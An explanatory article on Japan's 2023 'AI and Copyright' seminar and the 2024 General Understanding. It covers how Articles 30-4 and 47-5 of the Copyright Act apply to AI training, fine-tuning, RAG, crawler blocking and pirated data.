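# Japan's June 2023 "AI and Copyright" seminar and the 2024 General Understanding

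## The seminar, the law it explained and the document that followed

In June 2023 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers the country's Copyright Act, held a public seminar called "AI and Copyright" on how existing copyright law applies to generative AI. Generative AI systems produce text, images or music after training on very large collections of existing material. Developers copy that material to train the systems, and much of it is copyrighted. People who use the systems may then publish a picture or a story that resembles someone else's. The agency's Copyright Division explained when these acts need the copyright owner's permission. For training, its answer depended on Article 30-4, a provision Japan adopted in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

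After the seminar, a committee of experts issued a longer document, the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", on 15 March 2024. Neither text has the force of law, but both appeared before Japanese courts had developed a body of rulings on generative AI, so they were the closest thing to an official answer.

### Why the agency held a seminar

Under Japanese copyright law, anyone who wants to copy a work, put it online or sell copies of it needs the owner's permission, unless the Act provides an exception, as it does for private copying, quotation and use in schools. In 2023 many people could not tell how these rules applied to generative AI. The Copyright Division, whose English name is the Japan Copyright Office, recalls this worry in *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*.

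The push to explain the law came from the AI Strategy Council, which advises the government. Keiko Momii (2023), who headed the Copyright Division, reproduced the council's text of 26 May 2023 in slides dated 19 October, *最近の著作権政策の動向* ("Recent trends in copyright policy"). The council feared that generative AI would produce close imitations of existing works, and that infringements would become too numerous for individual owners to pursue. It also mentioned film and video makers who use the same tools to work faster. It recommended that the government first carefully make the existing law known, and only then bring in experts to work through the unclear points and consider what else to do.

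Four days later, on 30 May, the government released a one-page table, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩと著作権の関係等について* ("On the relationship between AI and copyright"). It first states that copyright protects creative expression but not bare facts or ideas, such as an artist's style. It then gives separate rules for developing an AI system and for using one. In the last box, the government promises to publicise this account quickly through seminars and similar events, and to have the agency sort out the open issues with legal scholars and lawyers. The June seminar fulfilled the first promise.

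The seminar was probably a webcast. The Cabinet Office's *著作権に関する普及啓発事業*, a budget sheet on copyright education for fiscal 2023, records that the agency had already moved its copyright seminars entirely online. The education programme's total budget that year was 21 million yen. In the deck of 19 October, Momii lists the seminar beside three other courses, for prefectural officials, for teachers and school technology staff, and for librarians, but lists no profession for the AI seminar. The agency later put the video and slides online. The National Diet Library's record of the slides, the agency's *AIと著作権* (2023), names the Copyright Division as author and no individual official.

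Seiichi Ueda, a patent attorney, quotes the seminar slides in *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025), an article from the Japan Patent Attorneys Association. The quoted passages cover infringement by AI output and whether such output can itself be a copyrighted work. The agency took a position on some points but only listed competing opinions on others, such as when an AI system's output depends on a work in its training data.

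The best guide to the order in which the division presented the material is a talk that Momii gave to a university symposium on 13 October 2023 under the seminar's own title. Momii (2023), in *AIと著作権*, covered the purpose of the Copyright Act, the rights of authors and the exceptions before turning to AI. The table of 30 May came next, almost word for word, followed by the history and text of Article 30-4, the test for infringing output, advice to users and a list of unfinished work. Momii explained the ordinary rules and then showed where AI falls under them, rather than treating AI as a special field of law.

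### What Article 30-4 permits

Under the main condition of Article 30-4, a person may use a work without permission if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let somebody else enjoy them. Reading a novel and screening a film for an audience are both enjoyment in this sense, but counting how often a word occurs in ten thousand novels is not.

The article names three cases:

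- testing, in order to develop or bring into practical use a technology for recording works or using them in some other way;
- information analysis, defined as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large amount of information;
- computer processing and similar uses in which no human being perceives the work's expression, with an exclusion for running a computer program that is itself the protected work.

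AI training falls under information analysis, one of the uses the article lists. The list is open, because the article also covers any other case in which the purpose is not enjoyment. It proved harder to tell whether a particular kind of training has an enjoyment purpose, and the agency discussed that problem only briefly in 2023.

Where the condition holds, the user may exploit the work "in any way", not only copy it. Momii's deck of 19 October gives two examples from AI development: collecting data from websites by automated means, which is legally reproduction, and publishing the finished training dataset on the web, which is public transmission. The permission applies to commercial developers on the same terms as university laboratories. JPAA says that, for developers, this breadth compares favourably with other countries' laws, and repeats a nickname Japan had acquired, the "paradise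 for machine learning".

The exception still has two limits. The use must not exceed what is considered necessary, and under the article's last clause, the proviso, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and how it is used. In the table and in both October decks, the agency illustrated the proviso with one example, copying a database that its owner sells for information analysis.

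### From the 2009 exception to the 2018 amendment

Japan introduced an exception for this kind of analysis in 2009, according to copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. In March 2017, a government committee on new kinds of information goods reported that Japan needed to encourage the making of AI. It identified the sharing of training data beyond a closed group of parties as one obstacle, and proposed to address this through the copyright exceptions. *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* ("On AI output and copyright"), a set of slides from the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters dated March 2023, shows an arrow from that proposal to the 2018 amendment. Article 30-4 in its present form took effect on 1 January 2019.

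The amendment rests on a way of sorting uses by how much they hurt the copyright owner. The Cultural Council, which advises the government on copyright among other things, divided them into three layers, as both of Momii's decks relate:

| Layer | Effect on the copyright owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not what the work is for; normally no harm | Processing in the back end of communications equipment; other uses without enjoyment |
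| 2 | Slight harm | Search and analysis services that show small parts of works along with new information |
| 3 | Possible conflict with the work's market, accepted for reasons of public policy | Quotation, education, access for disabled people, news reporting |

The council recommended flexible exceptions for the first two layers, with a general test that can cover technologies nobody has yet thought of. It placed information analysis in layer 1, and Article 30-4 is the result. The analysis services in layer 2 differ because they show customers parts of works.

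The agency also had a practical reason. According to Momii's deck of 19 October, developers in principle needed the owners' permission before the amendment, and asking for it item by item was difficult and unrealistic because a training set can contain billions of items. The requirement was not absolute, since the older law already had an exception for information analysis. However, the 2017 report suggests that the older law did not adequately cover the sharing of datasets.

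These justifications are separate, because licensing can be too costly to be practical even when unlicensed use harms owners. The claim that owners normally lose nothing comes from the layers, and the council settled on it before generative AI could produce an illustration in seconds. Critics have challenged that claim. JPAA reports that the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association and other bodies warned of content produced in great volume with no return to the owners of the training material, and of creators unable to carry on. Some critics want the article revised because, they say, its drafters did not foresee how fast generative AI would spread. If a model's output competes with the works it was trained on, the placing of AI training in layer 1 looks less secure than it did in 2018, though the proviso leaves room to address harmful cases without changing the law.

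### Two stages, two sets of rules

The table and the decks after it divide the life of an AI system into two stages. In the training stage, a developer collects works, copies them into a dataset and trains a model on it. In the output stage, someone uses the model to generate an image or a text, and perhaps uploads it or sells copies. The agency separates the stages because people do different things with works in each, so different articles of the Act apply.

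Momii's deck of 19 October goes through the acts involved in the output stage one by one. Entering an existing picture into a system may store a copy on a server, which is reproduction. Saving an output that contains an existing work is reproduction or adaptation. Uploading the output is public transmission, and selling prints of it is transfer. For all of these acts, the agency asked whether the result is similar to an existing work and depends on it, as it would for a drawing made by hand. An exception such as private copying may still excuse the user.

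Lawful training therefore does not guarantee that a model's output is lawful. A company can train a model on a cartoonist's work under Article 30-4, but a customer who publishes a near copy of one of the drawings can still infringe. Separating training from output also keeps the table short and easy to teach. The division is harder to apply when a developer trains a model specifically to reproduce certain works, because the intended output is then relevant to the purpose of the training. The agency had to return to such cases within months.

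Little of the law in the seminar was new. The agency had already interpreted Article 30-4 in guidance issued in October 2019, ten months after the article took effect. Its thinking on authorship was even older. Momii's deck of 19 October refers to a November 1993 report in which an advisory committee considered works made with computers. The June 2023 seminar was the first time the agency explained all this to the public in detail with generative AI as the subject.

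### From three open questions to the General Understanding

By then the government had conceded that explaining the law would not be enough. In its annual Intellectual Property Strategic Program, dated 9 June 2023, it named three questions that needed to be clarified through concrete cases. Okada lists them in English in slides for UNCITRAL, the UN trade law commission: how much a user must contribute creatively before AI output counts as a copyrighted work, when the use of output resembling a training work infringes, and when training unfairly damages the copyright holder's interests under Article 30-4.

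The job went to the Legal Subcommittee, a body under the Cultural Council's Copyright Subdivision. Its members are "law scholars, lawyers, judges and other experts", according to a description quoted in *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) by Copyright Agency, an Australian licensing body. The subcommittee held seven meetings from 26 July 2023 to 29 February 2024. According to the Japan Copyright Office, the government did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate.

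By October, the list of questions Momii showed audiences included one that was not in the June program, about which uses count as having no enjoyment purpose. The same slide lists what creators had told the subcommittee. Some objected that developers were training on pirated copies, that commercial companies paid nothing, and that people were using additional training to produce work in a particular artist's style. Some who did not use AI had been accused of using it. Other creators welcomed the tools as a new way of making things or a remedy for labour shortages.

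On 11 December the agency reported on the state of the debate in *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023) ("On the state of discussion in the Legal Subcommittee"). The questions had become much more specific and went well beyond the one-page table. They included whether a developer has an enjoyment purpose when fine-tuning a model to output its training data unchanged, and whether a developer may bypass a technical barrier that a website has set up against copying for training. Most of the questions concerned the training stage, which the table had made look like the simpler of the two stages.

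The agency published a draft at the subcommittee's fifth meeting on 20 December, as the law firm HARAKENZO notes in *Agency for Cultural Affairs releases “Draft Approach to AI and Copyright”* (2024). A public consultation then drew 24,938 comments. The final text, the Cultural Council's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), is known in English as the General Understanding.

The General Understanding states on its first page that it records the subcommittee's view at the time of publication, has no binding legal force, and does not give a final legal verdict on any existing AI system. The seminar slides have no more authority, since they are a ministry division's explanation of a statute. A judge hearing a dispute over training will interpret Article 30-4 afresh and may or may not find the subcommittee's reasoning persuasive, so a developer who follows the General Understanding fully has a good argument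 but is not immune from liability.

The subcommittee also undertook to review the text as needed in light of court decisions, new technology and developments abroad. So far the visible follow-up has mostly been separate documents. On 31 July 2024 the Copyright Division issued the agency's *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024) ("Checklist and guidance on AI and copyright"), which turns the General Understanding into practical steps for each group involved with generative AI. The agency and the economy ministry also ran a network in which companies such as Google and Adobe met associations of newspapers, cartoonists and actors. They summed up its work on 30 May 2025 in *AIと著作権に関する関係者ネットワークの総括* (2025).

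It is harder to tell from the council's recent business whether the General Understanding itself will change. The Copyright Subdivision met on 3 August 2026 to discuss the main issues for its new term, but the agency's notice of the meeting, *第26期第1回 文化審議会 著作権分科会（第76回）を開催します*, does not name them. The announced topic for the policy subcommittee's session of 9 November was piracy. Neither notice mentions a revision, which is weak evidence either way. The argument has not ended. In a Kansai TV report of 16 September 2026, *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI*, Ryo Shimanami, a law professor at Kobe University who takes part in the agency's discussions of AI and copyright, asked whether modern copyright law can keep its foundations now that something other than a person can create.

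## Training on existing works and the "enjoyment" test

In 2023 the agency told developers that they could, in principle, copy works to train an AI system without asking the owners. It gave one counter-example on the meaning of enjoyment, in Momii's deck of 13 October, in which someone extracts information from landscape photographs to make three-dimensional computer graphics. Article 30-4 does not cover the extraction if the aim is to make a video in which viewers can perceive the photographs' "essential expressive features", because enjoyment of the photographs is then one of the aims.

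The example took up a few lines of small print. The Legal Subcommittee later applied the same reasoning to much harder cases, including training image models on a single illustrator's drawings.

### Why the landscape photographs fail

Gai Matsushita, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, writes in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("On the application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to machine learning", 2025) that the seminar slides counted reading, watching films, listening to music and running a computer program as enjoyment. An act has an enjoyment purpose if it aims to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing the work. The agency set out this definition in its October 2019 guidance, and the subcommittee kept it.

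A person can look at a work without enjoying it in this sense. The General Understanding mentions engineers who copy a painting to test a camera or printer, and papermakers who copy one to develop Japanese paper suited to art reproductions. They may examine the painting very closely, but only to find out how well the equipment or paper performs. Officials preparing the 2018 amendment made the same distinction in a briefing paper that Matsushita quotes, contrasting recognising what a work looks like with savouring it. To determine the purpose of a use, a court would consider how the person used the work and the events that led up to the use, as well as the user's own account.

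A photograph of a valley records facts, such as the line of a ridge or the position of the trees, along with the photographer's choices of viewpoint, framing and light. A studio that extracts the terrain to build a virtual valley for a film, shown from new angles, needs only the facts. If the studio instead wants a scene with the photograph's composition and light, it wants its audience to experience what the photographer created. The software may perform the same calculations in both cases, and only the intended result differs.

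Japanese courts use the "essential features" of expression to decide whether one work is similar enough to another to infringe. The agency took this test for finished works and applied it to the result the user intends. This fits the economic reason for the exception, since an audience that can perceive the photographer's expression gets the benefit people pay for.

### One enjoyment purpose among several

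The second studio also has an analytical purpose, because it extracts data, but the subcommittee concluded that this was not enough for the exception to apply. A single act of copying can have several purposes, and Article 30-4 requires that enjoyment not be one of them. Under the General Understanding, an enjoyment purpose therefore rules out the exception even if it is not the main purpose.

The enjoyment test applies to the works a developer copies for training. The subcommittee explained in a footnote that the article refers to the thoughts or feelings expressed in "that work", meaning the copied work. If the test also covered output, most generative AI would fail it, because people build image and music generators so that somebody can enjoy the results. A developer can intend to enjoy the model's pictures without having an enjoyment purpose toward the pictures in the training set. Such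 a purpose is harder to rule out when the developer wants the creative expression of the training works to reappear in the output.

The agency's December 2023 paper addressed only the output of unchanged training data. The subcommittee's final text covers training meant to output "all or part" of the creative expression in the training works, so a developer who wants recognisable pieces of a drawing is treated the same as one who wants the whole drawing. The new wording also focuses the test on creative expression, which is what copyright protects.

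### Additional training and one creator's works

A company that trains a general model on billions of items seldom cares whether the model can reproduce any particular one. In additional training, someone trains an existing model further on a small set of works, often so that those works strongly influence its output. One popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model instead of retraining all of it.

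Deliberate overfitting is the General Understanding's clearest example of training with an enjoyment purpose. A model overfits when training makes it reproduce its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new material. Developers usually regard this as a fault, but if a developer seeks it to reproduce the training works' expression, an enjoyment purpose coexists with the analysis, and Article 30-4 does not apply. Nor does it apply to collecting and preparing the data for that training.

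The subcommittee was less definite about a developer who uses a small dataset and expects it to have a strong influence, but does not intend to reproduce its expression. In that case, the exception applies unless the facts show that the purpose was to generate material in which people can directly perceive the training works' creative expression. Matsushita notes that the text uses "intent" for the clear case and "purpose" for the doubtful one, and concludes that purpose decides both. That seems right, and it means that a developer's sincere denial of any intent to copy would not settle whether the exception applies.

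The same problem is most contentious when a model is trained on the works of one creator. A shared style alone is neither an infringement nor evidence of an enjoyment purpose, but the subcommittee added that a small body of work by one person may also share creative expression. Training meant to output that shared expression has an enjoyment purpose. The line between style and expression depends on the case, and the subcommittee gave no worked example.

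The agency repeated this position in its July 2024 checklist. The National Law Review's *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights* (2024) lists the cases the agency gives to developers, among them LoRA training on a few works of a specific creator "to output creative representations of the works". That purpose is part of the condition, and AXIES, an association that provides copyright teaching materials for Japanese universities, includes it in its short summary. Choosing to train on a single artist's works does not by itself disqualify a developer from the exception.

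### When lookalike output is evidence of purpose

Developers rarely write down that they want to copy someone's drawings, so copyright owners will often have to argue from what a model produces. The question is what the developer wanted when copying the works, and output is awkward evidence of that because it comes later, sometimes at someone else's request.

For this reason, the General Understanding does not normally infer an enjoyment purpose just because a model has produced material sharing a training work's creative expression. If such output occurs "remarkably frequently", that may be one factor supporting the inference. It does not count against the developer if users set out to obtain it, for instance through their instructions to the model. Some participants also thought that taking effective technical steps to prevent infringing output would be evidence of a developer's non-enjoyment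 purpose, but the text records this as an opinion, not as the subcommittee's conclusion.

Ueno, a member of the subcommittee, recounts that the draft of 20 December 2023 referred only to frequent output, without the word "remarkably." In a written comment of 2 January 2024, he warned that businesses might feel unable to rely on Article 30-4 unless they took measures to prevent at least frequent output resembling training works. The word was added as a result. The change favors developers, because a copyright owner who can show only that a model often reproduces training works now has a weaker argument. It is hard to tell how much weaker, because the subcommittee set no rate and did not explain how to measure one. For example, a model might reproduce one famous drawing on almost every request for it, but still do so in a tiny share of all its output.

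### A few dozen drawings by one illustrator

A person who downloads forty drawings by a working illustrator to fine-tune an image model needs permission or a copyright exception starting with the first download, before the model produces anything. Training may create further copies, depending on how the software works.

In one version, the drawings show a recurring figure with a distinctive face, an elaborate patterned coat and a particular arrangement of ornaments. The person wants the model to produce new scenes in which these drawn details reappear. The training is information analysis, but the person also wants viewers to perceive the illustrator's expression in the outputs. Article 30-4 therefore does not apply, even if no output matches any of the forty drawings as a whole.

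Suppose the person wants to imitate only the style: thin outlines, pale washes and large empty skies. The subjects, figures and compositions will be different. If a court regards these common traits as ideas, there is no enjoyment purpose and the main condition of Article 30-4 is met. The proviso must still be satisfied, and it is disputed whether imitating a style can harm an owner's market.

The files might be identical in both versions, so a court would need other evidence of what the person wanted. Labels naming the recurring figure would probably help the illustrator's case, as would test images the person kept because they matched the coat. The person's claim to want only the style would be more credible if they had discarded drawings of that figure and stopped training when its details began to reappear. If the finished model still repeatedly produced the coat in response to ordinary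 requests for a street scene, the illustrator could cite the passage on remarkably frequent output, though a single accidental appearance would prove little.

Under the General Understanding, a hobbyist who collects works to train a model for personal or household use may rely on the separate exception for private copying, whether or not Article 30-4 applies. That exception covers only copying, so it does not let the hobbyist give the forty drawings to others as a dataset or post them online. Article 30-4 would allow both for a qualifying use.

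If no exception applies, the illustrator can seek an injunction, and damages if the person acted intentionally or negligently. Intentional infringement can also be a crime. A court would not ordinarily order a trained model destroyed, because most models do not count as copies of their training works. But a model that is highly likely to generate material similar to those works may count as a copy. The subcommittee expected that courts could often order the destruction of models trained with an enjoyment purpose.

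### Retrieval-augmented generation and Article 47-5

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can reproduce a work even if the model was never trained on it. An operator copies documents into a database and usually converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that software uses to find passages related to a question. When a user asks something, the system retrieves relevant passages and the model uses them to write an answer.

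The subcommittee applied the purpose test to the copying that creates the database. Article 30-4 may cover this copying if the operator does not aim to output the documents' creative expression, but not if the operator aims to show users all or part of that expression. The landscape photograph example raises the same question, but the purpose is often easier to see here because the operator designs the form of the answers.

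An operator who fails the test may still have Article 47-5, the exception that the 2018 amendment created for the search and analysis services in layer 2. Such a service may show parts of works that are already public, within two main limits:

- The use must be minor, judged by the proportion of the work shown, the amount, the precision of the display and similar factors.
- The use must be incidental to the search or analysis. A service whose main purpose is to supply the work's expression does not qualify.

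The article's second paragraph permits preparatory copying, which the subcommittee thought could include building the vector database. Without that paragraph, an operator might be allowed to show a short extract but not to make the copy the extract comes from.

Ueno illustrates the article with two services that commentators and the agency had discussed before RAG became common. A plagiarism checker compares a submitted text with a large collection of others and displays the passages that match. A medical system analyses case reports and treatments to recommend a therapy, then shows portions of the material that support the recommendation. In both, customers want the result of the analysis, and the extract helps them check it. Ueno concludes that RAG output may also qualify if it is both minor and incidental.

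A system might retrieve a magazine article about a mountain hut to answer a walker's question. If it says in new words when the hut opens, it repeats a fact and none of the article's expression. If it also shows one sentence from the article, with a link, so that the walker can confirm the answer, Article 47-5 could plausibly cover that use. If it returns most of the article's text, the extract is no longer minor and the operator needs permission. Many commercial services will produce something in between, such as a long summary that follows its source closely, and newspapers have since sued such services.

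The article helps the person with the forty drawings much less. In the General Understanding, the subcommittee considered a generated image that contains the creative expression of an existing image. The existing image is then part of the product, so its use may not be incidental. In that case, the person generally needs the copyright owner's permission, even if only a small part of the existing image appears.

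### Whether information analysis can involve enjoyment at all

Copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi and former judge Makiko Takabe reject the idea that information analysis can also have an enjoyment purpose. According to Ueno, they argue that Article 30-4 lists information analysis as an example of use without enjoyment, so copying for analysis always meets its main condition. Takabe raised the matter at the Copyright Subdivision on 19 March 2024, four days after the date of the General Understanding.

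The article's wording supports them. It permits use in the listed cases "or in any other case" where enjoyment is not the purpose, which most naturally means that the listed cases already pass the test. The subcommittee accepted that information analysis is a non-enjoyment use but held that an additional purpose could disqualify it, and did not fully explain how both could be true.

Ueno finds the explanation in Article 47-5, which also covers information analysis, but for services that show users part of the works analysed, and has its own rule for preparatory copying. Ueno argues that the subcommittee understandably left such cases to Article 47-5 alone. The best evidence for this is the rule on preparatory copying, since operators of analysis services would hardly need a second permission to prepare their databases if Article 30-4 already allowed all copying for analysis. This is not proof,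 however, because Article 47-5 also covers search services, which would need the rule anyway.

Matsushita criticizes the subcommittee's reading for a different reason. Officials preparing the 2018 amendment justified machine learning by arguing that no human perceives the works during the process, and that without perception there can be no enjoyment. Training directly produces a set of numbers in which nobody can see a drawing. A picture appears only after someone, possibly a different person, takes the separate step of running the model. Matsushita would therefore exclude output from the assessment of training, even where the developer trains a model in order to reproduce expression.

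An example in Matsushita's own article makes this harder to accept. One of the amendment's drafters discussed a company that scans books for customers fully automatically. Nobody reads the books during scanning, but the scanning has an enjoyment purpose because customers will read the files afterwards. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce an illustrator's expression looks similar, except that the customer must enter a prompt. Matsushita considers that step decisive, but the difference seems slight if the developer chose the training precisely so that an ordinary prompt would produce that expression.

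Matsushita also argues from the law's history that the subcommittee has taken away something developers already had. The 2009 exception for information analysis contained no express enjoyment condition, and when parliament passed the 2018 amendment, it resolved that uses the old law was meant to allow should remain free. However, the agency had already described information analysis under the 2009 exception as use that does not aim at enjoying a work's expression, which weakens the argument.

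Scholars remain divided over whether analysis and enjoyment can coexist. Matsushita lists Koji Okumura and Toshiya Kaneko among those who accept that they can. Echi would let all analysis through the enjoyment test but has also argued that training aimed at one creator could fall under the proviso, which Ueno doubts, so the division is not simply between supporters of developers and supporters of artists. In Matsushita's view, owners lose nothing if the law waits to act until there is infringing output. That may be adequate when one company runs a model and controls what its customers receive. It is less reassuring to an illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model that anyone can download, because copies may appear on thousands of private computers where the illustrator will never see them.

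## Training that unreasonably harms the copyright owner

A developer with no enjoyment purpose can still lose the protection of Article 30-4 under its proviso, if the copying would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The Cabinet Office's table contains one example, a database sold for information analysis. Copying it clearly harms the owner, who built it for customers like that developer. Most illustrators, novelists and musicians don't sell such databases, so the example did not help them.

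### Where the database example came from

The 2009 exception for information analysis had a proviso that, as Ueno explains, excluded only "database works compiled for use by persons who carry out data analyses." In 2018, Parliament replaced that proviso with the general test of unreasonable prejudice. The agency used the old exclusion to illustrate the new test in its October 2019 guidance and again in 2023.

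Scholars disagree about how much further the new test goes. Because parliament wanted uses that were free under the old law to stay free, Ueno would apply the proviso to such uses only when someone copies a database made for analysis. Other kinds of harm might count for acts that became lawful only with the amendment, such as giving a dataset to someone else or putting it online. Echi disagrees. The subcommittee did not settle the matter. The General Understanding records the narrow reading as an opinion in one footnote and states in another that the discussion of databases does not rule out other cases.

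The proviso's wording and purpose both favour the wider reading. The wording no longer mentions databases, and the subcommittee explained the proviso as a safeguard needed because Article 30-4 is so broad. Such a safeguard would do little if it applied only to the one case the old law had named. To decide whether harm is unreasonable, the subcommittee would ask whether the use conflicts with the owner's market for the work or obstructs a potential future market, taking into account changes in technology and in how people use works.

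Newspapers were among the first to complain. In *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, the lawyer Kozo Yabe (2024) reports that the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association raised serious concerns in spring 2023, including that methods resembling RAG could infringe copyright. Creators told the subcommittee that AI systems would take their jobs by producing large amounts of material in their style or voice, neither of which copyright protects. They also feared that so much AI output would leave less room for new work.

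In its December 2023 paper, the agency asked whether the proviso covered cases beyond the database example, such as pirated copies. The General Understanding answers the objections largely by relying on the premise of the 2018 amendment that copying without an enjoyment purpose normally does not harm copyright owners. Yabe doubted that this answer would stop the newspapers from objecting.

### Imitations of style that displace demand

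An illustrator earns a living from children's book covers with a recognisable look. A developer trains a model on those covers, and publishers use it to make hundreds of new ones in the same style. The publishers stop commissioning the illustrator, although none of the new covers shares creative expression with an existing one.

The subcommittee accepted that AI output could replace demand for a particular creator. Its main conclusion was that this loss of demand is not unreasonable prejudice under the proviso if the output does not share the creative expression of the training works. The proviso protects copyright owners' interests, and copyright does not cover style.

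In "a certain number" of opinions, however, training might unreasonably harm an illustrator even if no output infringes, because the interests in the proviso are not necessarily the same as the losses that infringement causes. Ueno says this is the only part of the General Understanding where the subcommittee put a minority view in the main text instead of a footnote, after intense debate and repeated revisions. Outside the subcommittee, Kaneko shares Echi's view that the proviso can cover training aimed at one creator, because such training could damage the future market for that creator's works.

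Ueno sides with the majority and compares the case to reverse engineering, in which a company copies and studies a competitor's program to learn how it works. Lawyers agree that Article 30-4 covers this. Ueno doubts that the proviso would make the copying unlawful if the company later wrote its own program using the same unprotected algorithms and won the competitor's customers. He also worries that the minority's reading would discourage developers from building specialised models.

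The database example gives the minority some support, because copying a commercial training database harms its owner even if the finished model never outputs anything resembling the contents. Infringing output therefore cannot be the only harm that counts. But a developer who copies the database takes what its owner sells, whereas the illustrator loses work to new pictures that a human imitator could also have drawn lawfully. The minority's best answer is probably that one model can produce more covers in a day than a human imitator could in a career, and that under the subcommittee's own test, courts should consider changes in technology. The majority's view still fits better with the rest of copyright law.

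Someone who generates the imitations could be liable to the illustrator under other laws if they intentionally or negligently harm the illustrator's business or personality interests and the other conditions for such a claim are met. That liability would not make the training unlawful.

### A news site that also sells its data

The subcommittee extended the database example to websites. Suppose a newspaper publishes its articles for readers online and also sells them to companies through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. The API supplies the articles sorted by subject, place and date, ready for analysis. Without subscribing, a developer collects five years of articles from the public site using a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their contents, and trains a general language model on them. The developer does not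 want to reproduce the articles, so it passes the enjoyment test.

The newspaper then has to show that it sells a database work. Under Article 12-2 of the Copyright Act, copyright protects a database only if the selection or systematic arrangement of its information is creative. For a news database, Ueno finds this creativity in the choice of which events to cover. The newspaper must also have organised the database so that customers can readily analyse it. A database can qualify whether it is delivered online or sold on disc. In Ueno's view, however, an ordinary article archive does not qualify just because its owner licenses it for data mining.

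The amount the developer copied also matters, because copying part of a database can infringe if that part contains some of the database's creative selection or arrangement. Twenty scattered articles would show little of the editors' selection, but five years of articles might show a great deal. Ueno notes that the newspaper must also prove dependence on the database, as in any infringement case. This could be difficult because the crawler read web pages and may never have accessed the database. The newspaper could argue that the web pages and the database contain the same editorial selection, but the General Understanding does not address whether that would be enough.

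Finally, the copying must damage the market for the database. The developer has obtained for free much of what API customers pay for, which is good evidence of damage. However, the subcommittee thought that letting AI crawlers visit the newspaper's site freely would suggest that the database is not really for sale. Some participants would treat this free access only as a reason not to find the developer negligent.

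If the newspaper succeeds on all these points, the proviso may apply. The copying would then infringe its copyright in the database unless another exception covers it. Ueno adds that the newspaper could ask a court to stop the crawler before it finishes if the crawling is sufficiently likely to produce a copy of the database.

### Why the articles themselves remain usable

Suppose a freelance writer kept the copyright in one column on the site. The developer copied the column along with everything else, but the newspaper's claim against the training does not give the writer one. The newspaper lost a potential sale of its database. The writer can still sell the column to readers and other publishers, so under the General Understanding the training has not harmed the writer's market in the same way, and Article 30-4 still covers the copying of the column.

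This limit was missing from the version before the subcommittee at its last meeting, on 29 February 2024. That version stated that the proviso could apply to someone who gets around a website's block on crawlers, but did not specify whose copyright was at issue. Ueno asked repeatedly for the words "in relation to the relevant database work", and the subcommittee added them to the final text. A footnote explains that obstructing the future market for a database does not mean obstructing the market for each work in it.

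Ueno thinks the agency's July 2024 checklist blurs this distinction. In the part for rights holders, the agency correctly says that copying a database sold for AI training without a license is normally infringement. It then tells people who publish work online that they can legally prevent unlicensed training by selling a training database that includes that work. Ueno objects that the copyright in their own works still would not let them stop the training.

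An illustrator who followed the advice might place ten drawings in a commercial dataset of 50,000 images. If a developer copies the dataset without paying, the owner of the dataset's copyright may have a claim. If the developer instead collects the ten drawings from the illustrator's website, it has copied almost none of the dataset's selection, and the proviso probably does not help. The agency's advice would mislead this illustrator. It works better for someone who owns a large collection, sells it as a database and can show that a developer took a substantial part of the selection.

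### Sites that block AI crawlers

An owner's objection to AI training does not by itself trigger the proviso. The subcommittee reasoned that exceptions exist to allow use without the owner's permission, so they cannot stop applying whenever an owner refuses. In Germany, by contrast, owners can prevent commercial text and data mining by reserving their rights, as National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) notes.

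Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to access. A crawler can ignore the file, though the agency notes in the checklist that many organisations collecting training data have promised to respect it. Other sites require a password. Owners may use either method under Japanese copyright law, but the subcommittee did not decide whether either one receives the legal protection that the Act gives to certain technical locks.

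If a publisher blocks AI crawlers and has previously made or licensed databases for analysis, a court might infer that it plans to sell a database containing the site's data. A developer who gets around the block and collects large amounts of that data may then be obstructing a future market for the database, in which case the proviso may apply even though the database is not yet on sale.

The subcommittee's examples of publishers that both block crawlers and license data were all foreign. They included the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian, which offer data-mining licences and APIs, and Axel Springer, which licensed articles to OpenAI. Blocking several of the main AI crawlers, even if not all, can support the inference, partly because robots.txt offered no way to block every AI crawler while admitting other crawlers.

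This rule helps a newspaper with a licensing department much more than a cartoonist with a personal website. The cartoonist can put the same instructions in robots.txt, but without any sign of a planned database, those instructions only express an objection. The rule is also somewhat circular, because a court looks for a licensing market to decide whether developers need a licence, but developers have little reason to pay until they know they need one. Some participants doubted the rule for the opposite reason, arguing that getting around a block does not necessarily harm a future database market, or that the proviso should not apply even where it does.

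The subcommittee wanted developers to publish the names of their crawlers and copyright owners to announce the databases they sell or plan to sell. In the checklist, the agency advises developers to respect technical restrictions on collecting training data. Following this advice is safer than working out whether a particular website has a database market, but the agency also notes that ignoring a recommendation does not automatically create liability.

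### Copies known to be pirated

Article 30-4 does not require a developer to train on lawful copies. In 2023, according to reports repeated by National Law Review, education minister Keiko Nagaoka told a parliamentary committee that the exception applied even to content from illegal sites.

The subcommittee did not exclude pirated copies from the exception. It noted that often only the copyright owner can tell whether an online copy is unlawful. Unlawful copies range from whole comics on piracy sites to social media posts that quote slightly more than the law allows, and a developer collecting billions of items could not check them all.

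That explains leniency toward accidental collection, but not toward a developer who knowingly copies from a piracy site. The General Understanding says developers should strictly refrain from this and should also avoid encouraging piracy, for example by bringing advertising income to the sites. After the public consultation, the subcommittee added that copyright owners should tell developers about known piracy sites so that developers can exclude them.

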